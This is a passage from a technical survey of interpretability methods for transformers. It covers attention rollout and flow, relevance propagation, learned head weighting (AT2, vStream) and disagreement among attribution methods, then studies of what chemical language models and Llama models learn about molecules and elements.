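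Attention flow treats the weights as the capacities of pipes and calculates how much could flow from each word to the final vector. A path carries no more than its narrowest pipe allows. For "patient", the path through "metformin" can carry 0.3 and the path through "for" can carry 0.1, so its score is 0.4. "Metformin" scores 0.5 and "for" scores 0.6. The scores don't add up to 1 because each is calculated separately, and they are closer together than the rollout scores. In deeper models the paths share pipes, so the calculation needs a maximum-flow algorithm whose running time grows with the fourth power of the text's length. *AtMan* (2023) rules out attention flow for large language models for this reason.

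Abnar and Zuidema tested both methods on a six-layer transformer that predicts whether the next verb should be singular or plural. After "the key to the cabinets", for example, the answer depends on "key". They replaced each word in turn with an unknown-word token and measured the effect on the prediction. In the last layer, raw attention had a rank correlation of 0.29 with these effects, rollout 0.71 and flow 0.70. They also compared the scores with gradients, and on the verb task the correlations were 0.46 for raw attention, 0.54 for rollout and 0.61 for flow. On a DistilBERT sentiment classifier, rollout and flow improved only slightly on raw attention, with gradient correlations of 0.13 and 0.14 compared with 0.09.

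Both methods assume that the residual path always supplies half of each vector, that every head matters equally, and that content moves in proportion to attention. The last assumption fails whenever value vectors differ in length or direction, differences that contribution weights take into account. Both methods also leave out feed-forward steps. Like raw attention weights, their scores are never negative and are the same for every possible output. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore treats rollout as a description of how attention spreads information and not of how the model's vectors change.

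In models that predict the next token, early words are visible to more positions than late ones, and Abnar and Zuidema warned that both methods would favour early words unless researchers corrected for this. Attention sinks increase this bias. Suppose that every later position gives the first token 70% of its attention in every layer, which rollout halves to 35% to account for the residual connection. The share left for all other words is multiplied by 0.65 at each layer, so after ten layers rollout assigns about 99% of the influence to the first token.

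### Relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation works backwards from a single output score. At each step it divides a unit's relevance among its inputs in proportion to what they contributed:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ij}}{\sum_k x_k W_{kj}}\, R_j$$

If three inputs contribute 5, 2 and −1 to a neuron with a relevance of 3, they receive relevance scores of 2.5, 1 and −0.5. The scores still add up to 3, and the input with the negative contribution gets a negative score. Starting from the logit of "asthma" instead of "diabetes" gives different scores for the same text.

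*XAI for Transformers* (2022) introduced CP-LRP, which holds the attention weights fixed and sends all the relevance at an attention step to the value vectors. *AttnLRP*, by Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), sends half to the value vectors and half to the attention weights, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax to the queries and keys. In the first worked example, "metformin" supplied 2.68 of the 2.77 in the first entry of the head's output. If that entry has a relevance of 1, CP-LRP gives 0.97 to the value vector of "metformin". AttnLRP gives 0.48 to that vector and 0.48 to the attention weight on "metformin", so the words that made the head attend to "metformin" can also receive some credit.

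In feed-forward steps, the proportional rule applies to both matrices, and each neuron's nonlinearity passes its relevance on unchanged. Early versions of the method for transformers left these steps out, according to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025). Normalisation also passes relevance on unchanged, because a linear approximation at the current input would lose about 99% of it to a constant term. *Revisiting LRP* points out that these methods still ignore the relevance of word positions.

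Achtibat and colleagues compared methods of ranking tokens by relevance on Llama 2 with seven billion parameters. For each method, they removed tokens from most to least relevant, then in the opposite order, and measured the area between the two curves of the model's output. A larger area means a better ranking.

| Method | Film reviews | Next word on Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Random scores | −0.01 | −0.07 |
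| Attention rollout | −0.64 | −3.49 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.23 | 4.05 |
| Rollout weighted by gradients | 1.61 | 9.79 |
| CP-LRP | 1.72 | 7.85 |
| AttnLRP | 2.50 | 10.93 |

Plain rollout performed worse than random. Weighting the attention maps by gradients, which makes them specific to one output, brought their performance close to AttnLRP's on Wikipedia. Relevance propagation takes about as much computation as one backward pass, which computes gradients, whereas removing tokens one by one requires running the model once per token.

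It also scores the units inside the model, which gives researchers candidates to intervene on. When the model Phi-1.5 completed "The ice bear lives in the" with "Arctic", one of the most relevant neurons responded to texts about cold. Achtibat and colleagues switched it off and strongly activated a neuron associated with sweets, and the model placed ice bears in a candy store. Because they changed both neurons at once, the result doesn't show how much "Arctic" depended on the cold neuron.

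### Learning which heads to trust

Rollout treats all heads alike, although only some of them may reflect what the model uses. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, learn how much to rely on each head. Their method, AT2, gives a source $s$, which may be a token, a sentence or a paragraph, the score

$$\tau(s) = \sum_{\ell}\sum_{h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

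Here $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head $h$ in layer $\ell$ gives to the source, averaged over the tokens of the model's response, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's learned coefficient.

The coefficients are learned from ablations. For each of 2,000 training examples, the researchers ran 32 ablations. In each one, they hid a random selection of source tokens, half of them on average, by blocking all attention to those tokens in every layer. They then recorded how probable the original response still was. Training adjusted the coefficients to maximize the correlation between the summed scores of the visible sources and the response's probability, which was first converted to an unbounded scale.

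In an example with two heads and three sentences, the learned coefficients might be 0.1 for the first head and 0.9 for the second.

| Sentence | Attention, head 1 | Attention, head 2 | Plain average | AT2 score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.16 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 0.55 |

Cohen-Wang and colleagues used two measures of success. The top-$k$ drop is the fall in the log-probability of the response $Y$ when the $k$ highest-scoring sources are missing from the input $X$:

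$$\log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X \text{ without the top } k)$$

They set $k$ to 5. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests arbitrary combinations of sources. To compute it, they run many random ablations, add up the scores of the sources that remain in each, and take the rank correlation between these sums and the response's actual probabilities. In the example, suppose the response has a probability of 0.2 with only A and B visible, 0.5 with A and C, and 0.7 with B and C. The AT2 scores sum to 0.45, 0.71 and 0.84, which matches the order of the probabilities, so the LDS is 1. The plain averages sum to 0.65, 0.75 and 0.60, which gives an LDS of −0.5.

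They tested AT2 on Llama 3.1 and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about texts or summarised them. They also tested it on a DeepSeek reasoning model, tracing its final answers back to its written reasoning. AT2 consistently beat plain averaging and gradients. It did about as well as running many ablations on each new response and fitting a separate linear model to the results, which takes a lot of compute. Plain averaging did especially badly on Phi-3.5-mini. When that model listed the distances of a player's field goals in a football match, the average highlighted a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 highlighted tokens related to the statement.

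Training takes about 64,000 runs of the model. After that, scoring a response takes less than half the time of a single run, while the separate linear models need at least 32 runs per response for similar quality. Training therefore saves computation overall after roughly 2,000 responses. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used the scores to discard the less relevant passages before a model answered a question. Choosing passages this way improved the answers more than choosing them by plain averaging or by 32 ablations per question.

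AT2's training began with equal coefficients, which is the same as plain averaging, so all of its improvement over the average came from the ablations. The attention weights did contain information about influence, but averaging the heads obscured it. The useful heads also differed between models, with the large coefficients concentrated in the middle layers of Phi-3.5-mini and spread out in the other two models. Within a model, however, coefficients trained on a general dataset worked about as well as those trained on the task itself. *RCStat* (2025) selects heads using a statistic computed from the text and needs no ablations, but its selection step doesn't check whether those heads predict the effects of ablation.

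AT2 has an advantage over gradients in these tests because it was trained on the same kind of ablation the tests use. Basu and Chakraborty's results depended heavily on how they removed words, which is a reason to check AT2 with other kinds of removal. AT2 also adds up separate scores, so it misses cases where two sources matter only together. And since each head has one coefficient for all texts, AT2 can give more weight to a head that usually matters but cannot adjust that weight when the head attends to a token with an unusually short value vector.

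### Images and reasoning traces

Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the idea to models that reason in writing about an image. Their system, vStream, divides the image into regions such as objects or blocks of text and predicts how much each reasoning step depends on each region. Like AT2, it learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples with 32 ablations each, which took about 4.5 hours on one GPU. These are the averages for Qwen3-VL over five kinds of task.

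| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Average attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| vStream | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Random scores reach an LDS of 0.31, although they might be expected to score near zero. This is probably because they are all positive, so their sum tends to be higher when more of the image is visible, as does the probability of the original response. Average attention does only a little better, at 0.40. vStream matches the best of the slower methods in about a hundredth of the time, and the results for three other models are similar.

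The coefficients transferred less well between tasks than AT2's. A version trained only on mathematics had an LDS of 0.72 on mathematics and 0.54 on documents. Training on a mixture of tasks raised the score on documents to 0.74.

vStream's attributions are also least reliable when the language model is heading for a wrong answer, which is the case a person debugging it most wants to understand. Kang and colleagues trained vStream only on examples that the model had answered correctly. When the model went on to answer wrongly, the match between predicted and actual effects began to deteriorate about 20% of the way through the reasoning. Kang and colleagues treat this deterioration as a possible early warning of failure.

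### When attribution methods disagree

All these comparisons assume that ablation gives the right answer, but the result depends on what the researcher removes. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) scored several methods on BERT by their correlation with leave-one-out, which hides one word at a time. It also scored them with a removal test like the one Achtibat and colleagues used, where a larger gap between the two removal orders is better.

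| Method | Short reviews: correlation | Short reviews: gap | IMDb reviews: correlation | IMDb reviews: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

On short reviews, CP-LRP is clearly better than AttnLRP by the first measure and slightly worse by the second. On IMDb reviews, both methods have gaps twice as large as leave-one-out's, although they hardly correlate with it. A likely reason is that long reviews repeat the same opinion many times, so leave-one-out gives each phrase a low score.

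Attribution methods can give different scores even for a simple product. Suppose the output is $x_1x_2x_3$, with values 2, 3 and 4, so it equals 24. Setting any input to zero makes the output zero, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero gives each a score of 8, so that the scores add up to 24. AttnLRP splits relevance equally between the factors at each multiplication, and You et al. show that its scores therefore depend on how the factors are grouped. Computing $(x_1x_2)x_3$ gives scores of 6, 6 and 12, while $x_1(x_2x_3)$ gives 12, 6 and 6. Both programs compute the same function, so the function cannot explain the difference in scores. This flaw may matter less in a real transformer, where the softmax between the multiplications prevents this particular regrouping.

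Attribution methods also disagree outside transformers. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They also cite a proof by Bilodeau and colleagues that no method can have every property one might reasonably want. They conclude that an attribution is meaningful only relative to its assumptions, such as what counts as a missing word, and that studies should report those assumptions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) compares its own token scores with those of AttnLRP and CP-LRP but does not rank the methods, because there is no ground truth to compare them with.

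### Why one score per word may not be enough

Many attribution methods give each word a single number and treat the output as the sum of these numbers. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, prove that transformers cannot represent such a model, which would have the form

$$F(t_1, \ldots, t_n) = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} w(t_i)$$

where $b$ is a constant and $w(t_i)$ is the weight of word $t_i$.

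The proof uses a text that repeats one word. If "perfect" has a weight of 1.5 and $b$ is zero, an additive model gives 1.5 for one "perfect", 3 for two and 4.5 for three. In a transformer, identical words have identical value vectors. Attention weights add up to 1, so the weighted average of these vectors is the same however many there are. Every later step then receives the same input, and the same argument applies to the next layer. The output therefore cannot grow with the number of repetitions, so a transformer cannot match an additive model unless the additive model's output is constant or depends on the first word alone.

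The proof leaves out position vectors, which would let a model tell one "perfect" from three. It also relies on texts that contain nothing but the repeated word. If a start-of-text marker gets the same attention score as each "perfect", the word's total share of the attention is 1/2 when it appears once, 2/3 when it appears twice and 3/4 when it appears three times, so the output can change with repetition. Leemann and colleagues argue that a network of reasonable size still could not learn to undo the averaging for all texts. To test this, they generated texts whose labels followed an additive rule and trained unmodified versions of BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 on them. The transformers' outputs hardly changed as "perfect" was repeated, while those of simple fully connected networks trained on the same data came close to the correct rising line.

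Their alternative, SLALOM, gives each word a value $v$ and an importance $s$:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

Suppose that "perfect" has a value of 2 and "boring" a value of −2, and that $e^s$ is 3 for "perfect" and 1 for "boring". A text with one of each scores (3 × 2 − 1 × 2)/4 = 1. Adding a second "perfect" raises the score to 10/7, or about 1.43. But adding a second "perfect" to a text that contains only "perfect" leaves the score at 2, so no single number for "perfect" describes its effect in both cases.

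Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random words from real reviews and used each method's scores to predict how much the output would change. SLALOM's squared error was up to 70% lower than that of the next best method, relevance propagation. On a test that used only the ranking of the words, SLALOM did no better than SHAP, which gives each word one score.

This helps explain how AT2 can work even though it adds up scores. LDS depends only on the order of the predicted effects, and AT2 computes new scores for each text, so it doesn't need one additive rule that holds for all texts. Additive scores can be good enough to decide which sentence of a discharge summary to examine first. But to find out what the model would output without the whole medication list, it is better to remove the list and run the model again.

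## What do models trained on molecules learn about chemistry?

Removing part of an input can show what an output depended on, but it reveals little about what the model has learned about its subject. Chemistry is a good subject for studying what models learn, because a computer program can determine exactly whether a piece of text describes a possible molecule, which groups of atoms the molecule contains and how much it weighs. Most of this research uses chemical language models, which are transformers trained on molecules written as text and are usually much smaller than general language models.

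### One molecule, many strings

SMILES, the most common notation, represents a molecule as a line of characters. Aspirin, for example, is `CC(=O)Oc1ccccc1C(=O)O`. Each C or O is a carbon or oxygen atom. Atoms next to each other in the string usually share a bond, and an equals sign marks a double bond. Most hydrogen atoms are left out because the bonding rules determine how many there are.

In SMILES strings, parentheses enclose a branch. In `CC(=O)O`, the second carbon has a double bond to the oxygen inside the parentheses, and the chain then continues from that carbon to the next oxygen. Lower-case letters mark atoms in an aromatic ring, such as benzene. A pair of matching digits shows that the atoms just before them share a bond that closes a ring, so the two 1s in `c1ccccc1` join the six carbons into a ring.

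A string can start from any atom, so the same molecule can be written in many ways. Starting from the other end of aspirin, for example, gives `OC(=O)c1ccccc1OC(C)=O`. Chemists use software to choose one standard version, called the canonical string, and the chemical models below learned from canonical strings. Deleting just the second 1 from aspirin's string leaves the ring unclosed, so the string no longer describes a molecule.

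A model could write valid strings because it has learned chemistry, such as the fact that carbon forms four bonds, or because it has learned patterns in the notation, such as the rule that every opening parenthesis needs a closing one. Kenneth, Adams and colleagues (2026) note in *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* that some researchers suspect the models of exploiting surface patterns. The two kinds of knowledge overlap, since bonding rules also produce patterns in strings. Writing the same molecule as a different string helps to distinguish them, because only the notation changes.

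### Heads that close rings and branches

In *Circuits, Features, and Heuristics in Molecular Transformers*, Varadi, Marosi and Antal (2025) trained a transformer with 25 million parameters on about 244 million drug-like molecules. The model generates a molecule one token at a time and has six layers, numbered from 0, with eight attention heads each. The researchers looked for heads that match a closing ring digit or parenthesis with the one that opened it.

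For each head, they measured how much attention the closing token gives to the correct opener. They then removed the head and measured how much the correct token's logit lead shrank, compared with the change for unrelated tokens. They also generated 10,000 molecules without the head and counted how many were valid. Almost all of the intact model's molecules are valid.

| Head removed | Attention to the correct opener | Loss of lead in logits | Valid molecules without it |
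|---|---|---|---|
| Ring head in layer 2 | 30.7% | 0.51 | 79.6% |
| Ring head in layer 1 | 3.3% | 4.98 | 25.4% |
| Branch head in layer 2 | 49.0% | 0.58 | 63.7% |
| Random head (average of ten) | – | – | 90.3% |

Judging the ring heads by their attention would have identified the wrong one as most important. The head in layer 2 attends strongly to the opening digit, but most molecules are still valid without it. Removing the head in layer 1, which hardly attends to that digit, makes three quarters of the molecules invalid. The loss of 4.98 is also large, since a lead of that size makes one token about 145 times as probable as another.

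Varadi and colleagues call the head in layer 2 a pointer and the one in layer 1 a writer. The writer can't be using the pointer's output at the same position, because layer 1 runs first. They suggest that the writer applies a heuristic while heads in layer 2 keep track of open rings. Alternatively, a head in layer 0 may have already copied information about the open ring to a nearby position, so the writer can use it without attending to the digit.

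The attention score may also be measured at the wrong position. It records attention from the closing digit, but a model that generates from left to right predicts that digit at the position before, so a head that helps to predict it must act there.

Attention and ablation agree better for branches. One head gives almost half its attention to the correct opening parenthesis, and removing it does much more damage than removing a random head. But this head, like the two ring heads, deals with the notation, and a model could match parentheses and digits perfectly without having learned anything about atoms.

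### Keeping count of bonds

The number of bonds an atom can still form is closer to real chemistry. In aspirin's string, once the model has read `CC`, the second carbon has used one of its four bonds and has three left. A double bond to one oxygen uses two of those, and a single bond to the next oxygen uses the last.

Varadi and colleagues trained a probe on each layer to predict this remaining number, from 0 to 4. Accuracy rose from 81.4% in layer 0 to 99.1% in layer 3, then fell slightly. The number is therefore easy to read from the residual stream.

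To test whether the model uses this information, researchers added the probe's direction for "more remaining bonds" to the residual stream at layer 3, at points where the model chooses a bond. At the strongest setting, the logit for a triple bond rose by 0.047 and the logit for a double bond by 0.017, while the logit for a single bond fell by 0.007. Subtracting the direction had the opposite effects.

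These changes go the way chemistry predicts, but they are tiny. A rise of 0.047 makes a triple bond only about 5% more probable relative to a token whose logit stays the same, and few of the model's choices changed. Varadi and colleagues think this shows that the model can keep its molecules valid even when something disturbs the residual stream. Another possible explanation is that later layers get the information from a different direction, since training a probe only finds one that predicts the labels well.

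### When the same molecule is written differently

If a model represents the molecule and not just the string, its features should stay much the same when the same molecule is written as a different string. Varadi and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders of several sizes on each layer and compared the features for canonical and rewritten strings. The table gives the cosine similarity between the two sets of feature strengths, where 1 means the strengths are in the same proportions.

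| Layer | Autoencoder with 2,048 features | Autoencoder with 8,192 features |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

Only layer 0 is clearly robust to rewriting a molecule as a different string, although the first two layers have been described as robust. This stability is weak evidence of chemical knowledge, because an oxygen is written as O in either string, and a layer that registered little more than individual characters would also be stable. In the deeper layers, the result depends heavily on the size of the autoencoder, so it doesn't measure the model alone.

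This model was also unlikely to pass the test, because it processes text from left to right. The acid group comes after the ring in aspirin's canonical string but before it in the rewritten one, so the model processes the same ring carbon with different preceding context.

Kenneth and colleagues studied MolFormer, which learned by filling in hidden tokens. It is an encoder, so every token can attend to the whole string. They trained sparse autoencoders with 3,072 features on five of its 12 layers. Many features in the early layers track position. One in layer 1, for example, responds to non-aromatic carbons, more strongly towards the end of the string. Such features are less common in later layers.

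The researchers then rewrote the strings for 20,000 molecules in up to five ways each. They also made about 300,000 invalid strings by introducing errors, such as an unclosed ring or an atom with too many bonds. For each feature, they took its highest activation anywhere in the string, so that moving an atom within the string would not by itself change the result. Rewriting a string generally changed the features more than making it invalid did, even though the rewritten string still described the same molecule.

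An invalid string can reasonably stay close to the original, since a chemist would also recognise aspirin with one digit missing. The larger change for rewritten strings is harder to reconcile with the idea that MolFormer represents molecules independently of notation. Kenneth and colleagues point out that errors mostly leave the tokens in order, whereas rewriting shuffles them and so disturbs the position features. The model had also trained only on canonical strings, and they suggest that including rewritten ones might reduce the problem.

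To test whether position features were responsible, they replaced the values of these features in the rewritten strings with the values from the canonical strings. They could do this only for the 21,545 pairs with the same number of tokens. Replacing the values in layers 1 and 3 greatly reduced the number of other features that differed strongly in layers 9 and 12. When they also replaced the values in layer 6, only one such feature remained in layer 9 and none in layer 12.

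Replacing the values in layer 1 alone, however, increased the differences in layer 3. Kenneth and colleagues do not report replacing the same number of other features for comparison, so some of the improvement may come from copying in any information from the canonical string, whether or not it concerns position.

In both studies, rewriting a string changes the deeper layers, but the results differ for the early ones. In Varadi and colleagues' model, the first layer is the most stable, while in MolFormer the disruption seems to start in the early layers and spread. The models process strings differently, and the studies also compare features differently, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results.

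### Features for groups of atoms

Representations that depend on notation can still contain chemical information. In the middle layers of MolFormer, Kenneth and colleagues found features for atoms in particular surroundings. Amides and carboxylic acids both contain a carbon double-bonded to oxygen. In an amide, that carbon is also bonded to nitrogen, and in a carboxylic acid, to a second oxygen. The autoencoder had one feature for each of these three bonds and represented either group by combining them, rather than having a separate feature for each group. The researchers had expected features for whole groups to become more common in later layers, but they found no clear trend.

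Varadi and colleagues found a feature for the second nitrogen of a urea group and another for fluorine attached to an aromatic ring. To see how common such features are, they took 31 chemical fragments and scored how selectively the best feature for each one responded to it. They compared these scores with those for randomly rotated axes and principal components, the directions along which the representations vary most.

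The autoencoder did best on 25 of the 31 fragments, but on amides its best feature scored 0.22, compared with 0.49 for a random axis. The model's original axes scored zero on every fragment. Rotating them adds no information, so the zeros suggest a problem with that part of the comparison.

Cohen, Hasson and Tanovic (2025), in *Unveiling Latent Knowledge in Chemistry Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, studied SMI-TED, a model with 289 million parameters. It compresses a whole molecule into one vector of 768 numbers, then rebuilds the molecule's text string from it. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 6,144 features on five million of these vectors and used F1 scores to measure how well single features and single neurons could detect 14 chemical groups.

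| Group | Share of training molecules | Best feature | Best neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alkyl carbon | 88.3% | 0.945 | 0.938 |
| Carbonyl | 51.2% | 0.745 | 0.735 |
| Hydroxyl | 39.6% | 0.838 | 0.654 |
| Thiol | 1.0% | 0.900 | 0.135 |
| Nitrate | 0.1% | 1.000 | 0.056 |

The autoencoder's advantage is greatest for rare groups, as the superposition hypothesis predicts. But the autoencoder has eight times as many features to choose from as the model has neurons, which favours it in this comparison. The scores for rare groups may also be based on very few molecules. Two other rare groups score 0.667 and 0.571, or 2/3 and 4/7, which are typical results when a test contains only a few positive cases.

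A fairer comparison lets a probe combine all the neurons. Balaji, Chitsaz and colleagues (2026) did this in *A Large Scale Investigation of Scaling Limits in Chemical Language Models*. They trained NovoMolGen, a family of chemical models with 0.5 million to one billion parameters, and probed a model with 32 million parameters for the ten most common functional groups.

A probe on all the neurons had F1 scores of at least 0.95 for every group. A probe on the autoencoder's features scored higher on seven groups, by at most 0.034, and slightly lower on the other three. The information was therefore easy to read without an autoencoder. The autoencoder can still help by providing a single feature that a researcher can label and switch off.

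Cohen and colleagues switched off features in SMI-TED by setting one at a time to zero and letting the model rebuild the molecule. Switching off a carbonyl feature, for example, removed the carbonyl group and left the rest of the structure in place. Of 2,501 features active on a set of drug-like molecules, 749 produced new valid molecules when switched off. Changing single neurons produced none, but this may have been a milder intervention because it set each neuron to its average value instead of zero.

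These interventions change SMI-TED's output in specific ways, but the model's task in this experiment is to rebuild a string. If switching off a feature removes a carbonyl group from the output, the feature could represent the group itself or the characters `C(=O)` that usually describe it. Repeating the experiment with the same molecules written as different strings would help to distinguish the two.

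### Predicting what a drug does

Kenneth and colleagues also tested whether MolFormer's features help predict properties that matter for drugs, such as absorption, metabolism and toxicity. They trained simple linear models on four kinds of input: the autoencoder's features, MolFormer's own vectors, chemical fingerprints (lists of the small structures in a molecule) and 12 standard descriptors such as molecular weight. The autoencoder's features gave the best result on 16 of 21 tasks, MolFormer's own vectors on four and the descriptors on one.

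Most of the differences are small. The autoencoder's features scored 0.82 at predicting whether a molecule causes mutations, while fingerprints and MolFormer's vectors both scored 0.81; guessing would score 0.5. Each score is an average over only three splits of the data. The tests show that MolFormer's representations contain useful chemical information, but often little more than a list of small structures does.

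The features used in the mutation predictions make chemical sense. The three with the largest positive weights respond to nitrogen bonded to nitrogen, to nitro groups and to azides, all of which occur in known mutagens. But when Kenneth and colleagues removed the top three features for each task, performance hardly fell. It fell substantially only after they removed 512 or more. The information is spread over many features, and those easiest to interpret are not essential even to the linear model.

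Cohen and colleagues found a similar result for toxicity to mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy. A classifier trained on the features did no better than one trained on the neurons. The first gave significant weight to only 19 features, while the second gave significant weight to 213 neurons, which they take as a sign that the autoencoder isolates the relevant information. But there were more features (6,144) than molecules (3,742), so ordinary significance tests may not be reliable.

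Another feature may represent more than molecular structure. It responds selectively to three compounds that all act on the three main types of opioid receptor. Two are closely related, but the third is about as similar to them as a random molecule might be. The largest structure that all three share also occurs in 247 other molecules, so that structure alone does not explain the feature.

If the feature represents opioid activity, the model has learned something about what drugs do from their strings alone. But Cohen and colleagues found it by searching all the features for the one whose molecules shared the most biological targets, and such a search is likely to turn up a few striking coincidences. A good test would be whether the feature also responds to other opioids with unrelated structures.

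NovoMolGen learns the notation for molecules before information about their properties becomes readable. Balaji and colleagues trained one probe to distinguish valid strings from corrupted ones and others to predict molecular properties. In the model with 32 million parameters, the probe for valid strings made 90% of its eventual improvement by the time the model had trained on about three million tokens. Probes for physical properties such as molecular weight needed about 48 million.

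All of this information was easier to read from larger models. The "design objectives" and "design score" measures below come from a set of 22 molecular design tasks. The values for properties and objectives are R², the share of the variation that a probe's predictions account for.

| Measure | 0.5 million parameters | 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Valid or corrupted string (accuracy) | 0.86 | 0.99 |
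| Physical properties (R²) | 0.74 | 0.94 |
| Predicted binding to proteins (R²) | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| Design objectives (R²) | 0.57 | 0.78 |

Part of this improvement may come from the probes, since larger models usually have longer vectors, which give a probe more numbers to work with. But the larger models were not much better at designing molecules. After further training on the 22 tasks, a model with five million parameters scored a total of 16.45, and one with a billion parameters scored 16.68.

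A better probe result did not predict better performance at designing molecules. One explanation is that the larger models contain chemical information that they don't use in design. Another is that the tasks are too easy to reveal a difference. Six of the 22 scores were already above 0.9 out of 1 in a model with 32 million parameters, and Balaji and colleagues say that the benchmark mainly measures how efficiently the extra training exploits the scoring program.

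### The periodic table in a general language model

General language models learn chemistry mostly from ordinary text. In *The Representation and Recall of Interwoven Structured Knowledge in LLMs*, Lei and Cooper (2025) studied how Llama models represent the first 50 chemical elements. They used prompts such as "The atomic number of Mg is" and saved the vector at the last token in every layer. An element's atomic number gives its place in the sequence of elements. Its group is its column in the periodic table, and elements in the same group tend to behave alike.

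Probes could predict an element's group from these vectors even when the prompt was only about its atomic number. In the early and middle layers, they did about as well as when the prompt was about the group, but in later layers they did much worse. The model seems to retrieve related facts about an element and then narrow them to those the answer requires. The test may be flawed, because each element appears in 11 prompts. Unless all 11 were kept together when the data was divided into training and test sets, a probe could learn to identify the element and memorise its group.

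Lei and Cooper then ran a stronger test. They proposed that the model arranges the elements in a spiral, with each element at the point

$$f = (\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta,\ r), \qquad \theta = \frac{2\pi g}{18}$$

where $r$ is the atomic number and $g$ is the group, from 1 to 18. Magnesium has atomic number 12 and is in group 2, so it is at (0.77, 0.64, 12). Calcium, which is in the same group and has atomic number 20, is directly above it at (0.77, 0.64, 20). The spiral makes one turn for each full row of the periodic table.

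They fitted a linear map $W$ from the model's vectors, reduced to fewer dimensions, to the points on the spiral. To build a vector for a chosen element without using the model's own vector for it, they ran the map backwards:

$$\hat{h} = \bar{h} + W^{+}(f_0 - \bar{f})$$

Here $\bar{h}$ is the average vector of the other elements, $\bar{f}$ is the point the map assigns to this average, $f_0$ is the chosen element's point, and $W^{+}$ reverses the map as closely as possible. They gave the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 the prompt "In the periodic table, the atomic number of element". In layer 20 they replaced the vector at the last word with $\hat{h}$ and checked which number the model produced.

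They repeated the test with other arrangements. In the widening spiral, the circle grows with atomic number.

| Arrangement | Answers within 2 of the correct number | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Widening spiral | 72% | 0.82 |
| Spiral | 70% | 0.76 |
| Grid of atomic number, group and row | 48% | 0.81 |
| Straight line by atomic number | 38% | 0.89 |
| Spiral with the groups shuffled | 20% | 0.64 |
| Line with the atomic numbers shuffled | 10% | 0.01 |
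| Widening spiral, prompt about plain numbers | 48% | −0.49 |

The shuffled spiral is the most informative control because it keeps the same shape and the correct atomic numbers but assigns the elements to the wrong groups. This change reduced the share of close answers from 70% to 20%, so information about groups matters even when the model only has to produce an atomic number.

The exact shape is less certain. The spirals give more close answers than the straight line, but the straight line has the highest R², which penalises large errors heavily, so some of the spirals' errors are larger. In the test with plain numbers, which have no chemical groups, 48% of answers were still within 2 of the correct value, a higher share than the straight line achieved for elements. Some of the spiral's success may therefore come from how the model represents numbers in general.

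*Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations* (2026) reports organised structure for colour, pitch, taste and emotion, and cites the spiral as an earlier example.

### Compounds in general language models

Elements are much easier for a model to learn than compounds. There are few elements, and textbooks repeat their properties many times, whereas a model's first exposure to many molecules will be in a prompt, where it has to work out their structure from the notation.

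*Rethinking Molecular Text Representations for LLMs* (2026) probed a general model's 24th layer for three properties of 1,000 molecules written in different notations: molecular weight, polar surface area and how readily the molecule dissolves in fat compared with water. SMILES was among the notations that gave the best results, probably because the model had seen it often in training. An XML notation that lists the atoms and bonds explicitly gave worse results.

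The notations that worked best for probes did not always help the model most on chemistry benchmarks. The paper suggests that a model may work out some properties while it writes an answer, instead of storing them where a linear probe can read them. A model may therefore still be able to find the answer when a probe does poorly.

Predicting molecular weight or surface area well doesn't require full knowledge of a molecule's structure. Counting the atoms written in a SMILES string gives a fair estimate of the weight, even without information about which atoms share bonds, though the estimate is inexact because the string leaves out most hydrogen atoms. *Back to Basics* (2026) tested structure more directly with eight tasks, chiefly converting SMILES strings into graphs of atoms and bonds and back. The general language models in the study failed to recover basic parts of this structure. Their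 answers don't show whether the missing information was absent from their representations or present but unused.

None of these studies examines chemical names. A general model may have been trained on thousands of sentences about aspirin and be able to parse its SMILES string without connecting the two in a single representation. One way to test for a connection would be to train a probe for chemical groups on SMILES strings, then apply it to the names of the same compounds.

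## How do language models represent medical concepts?

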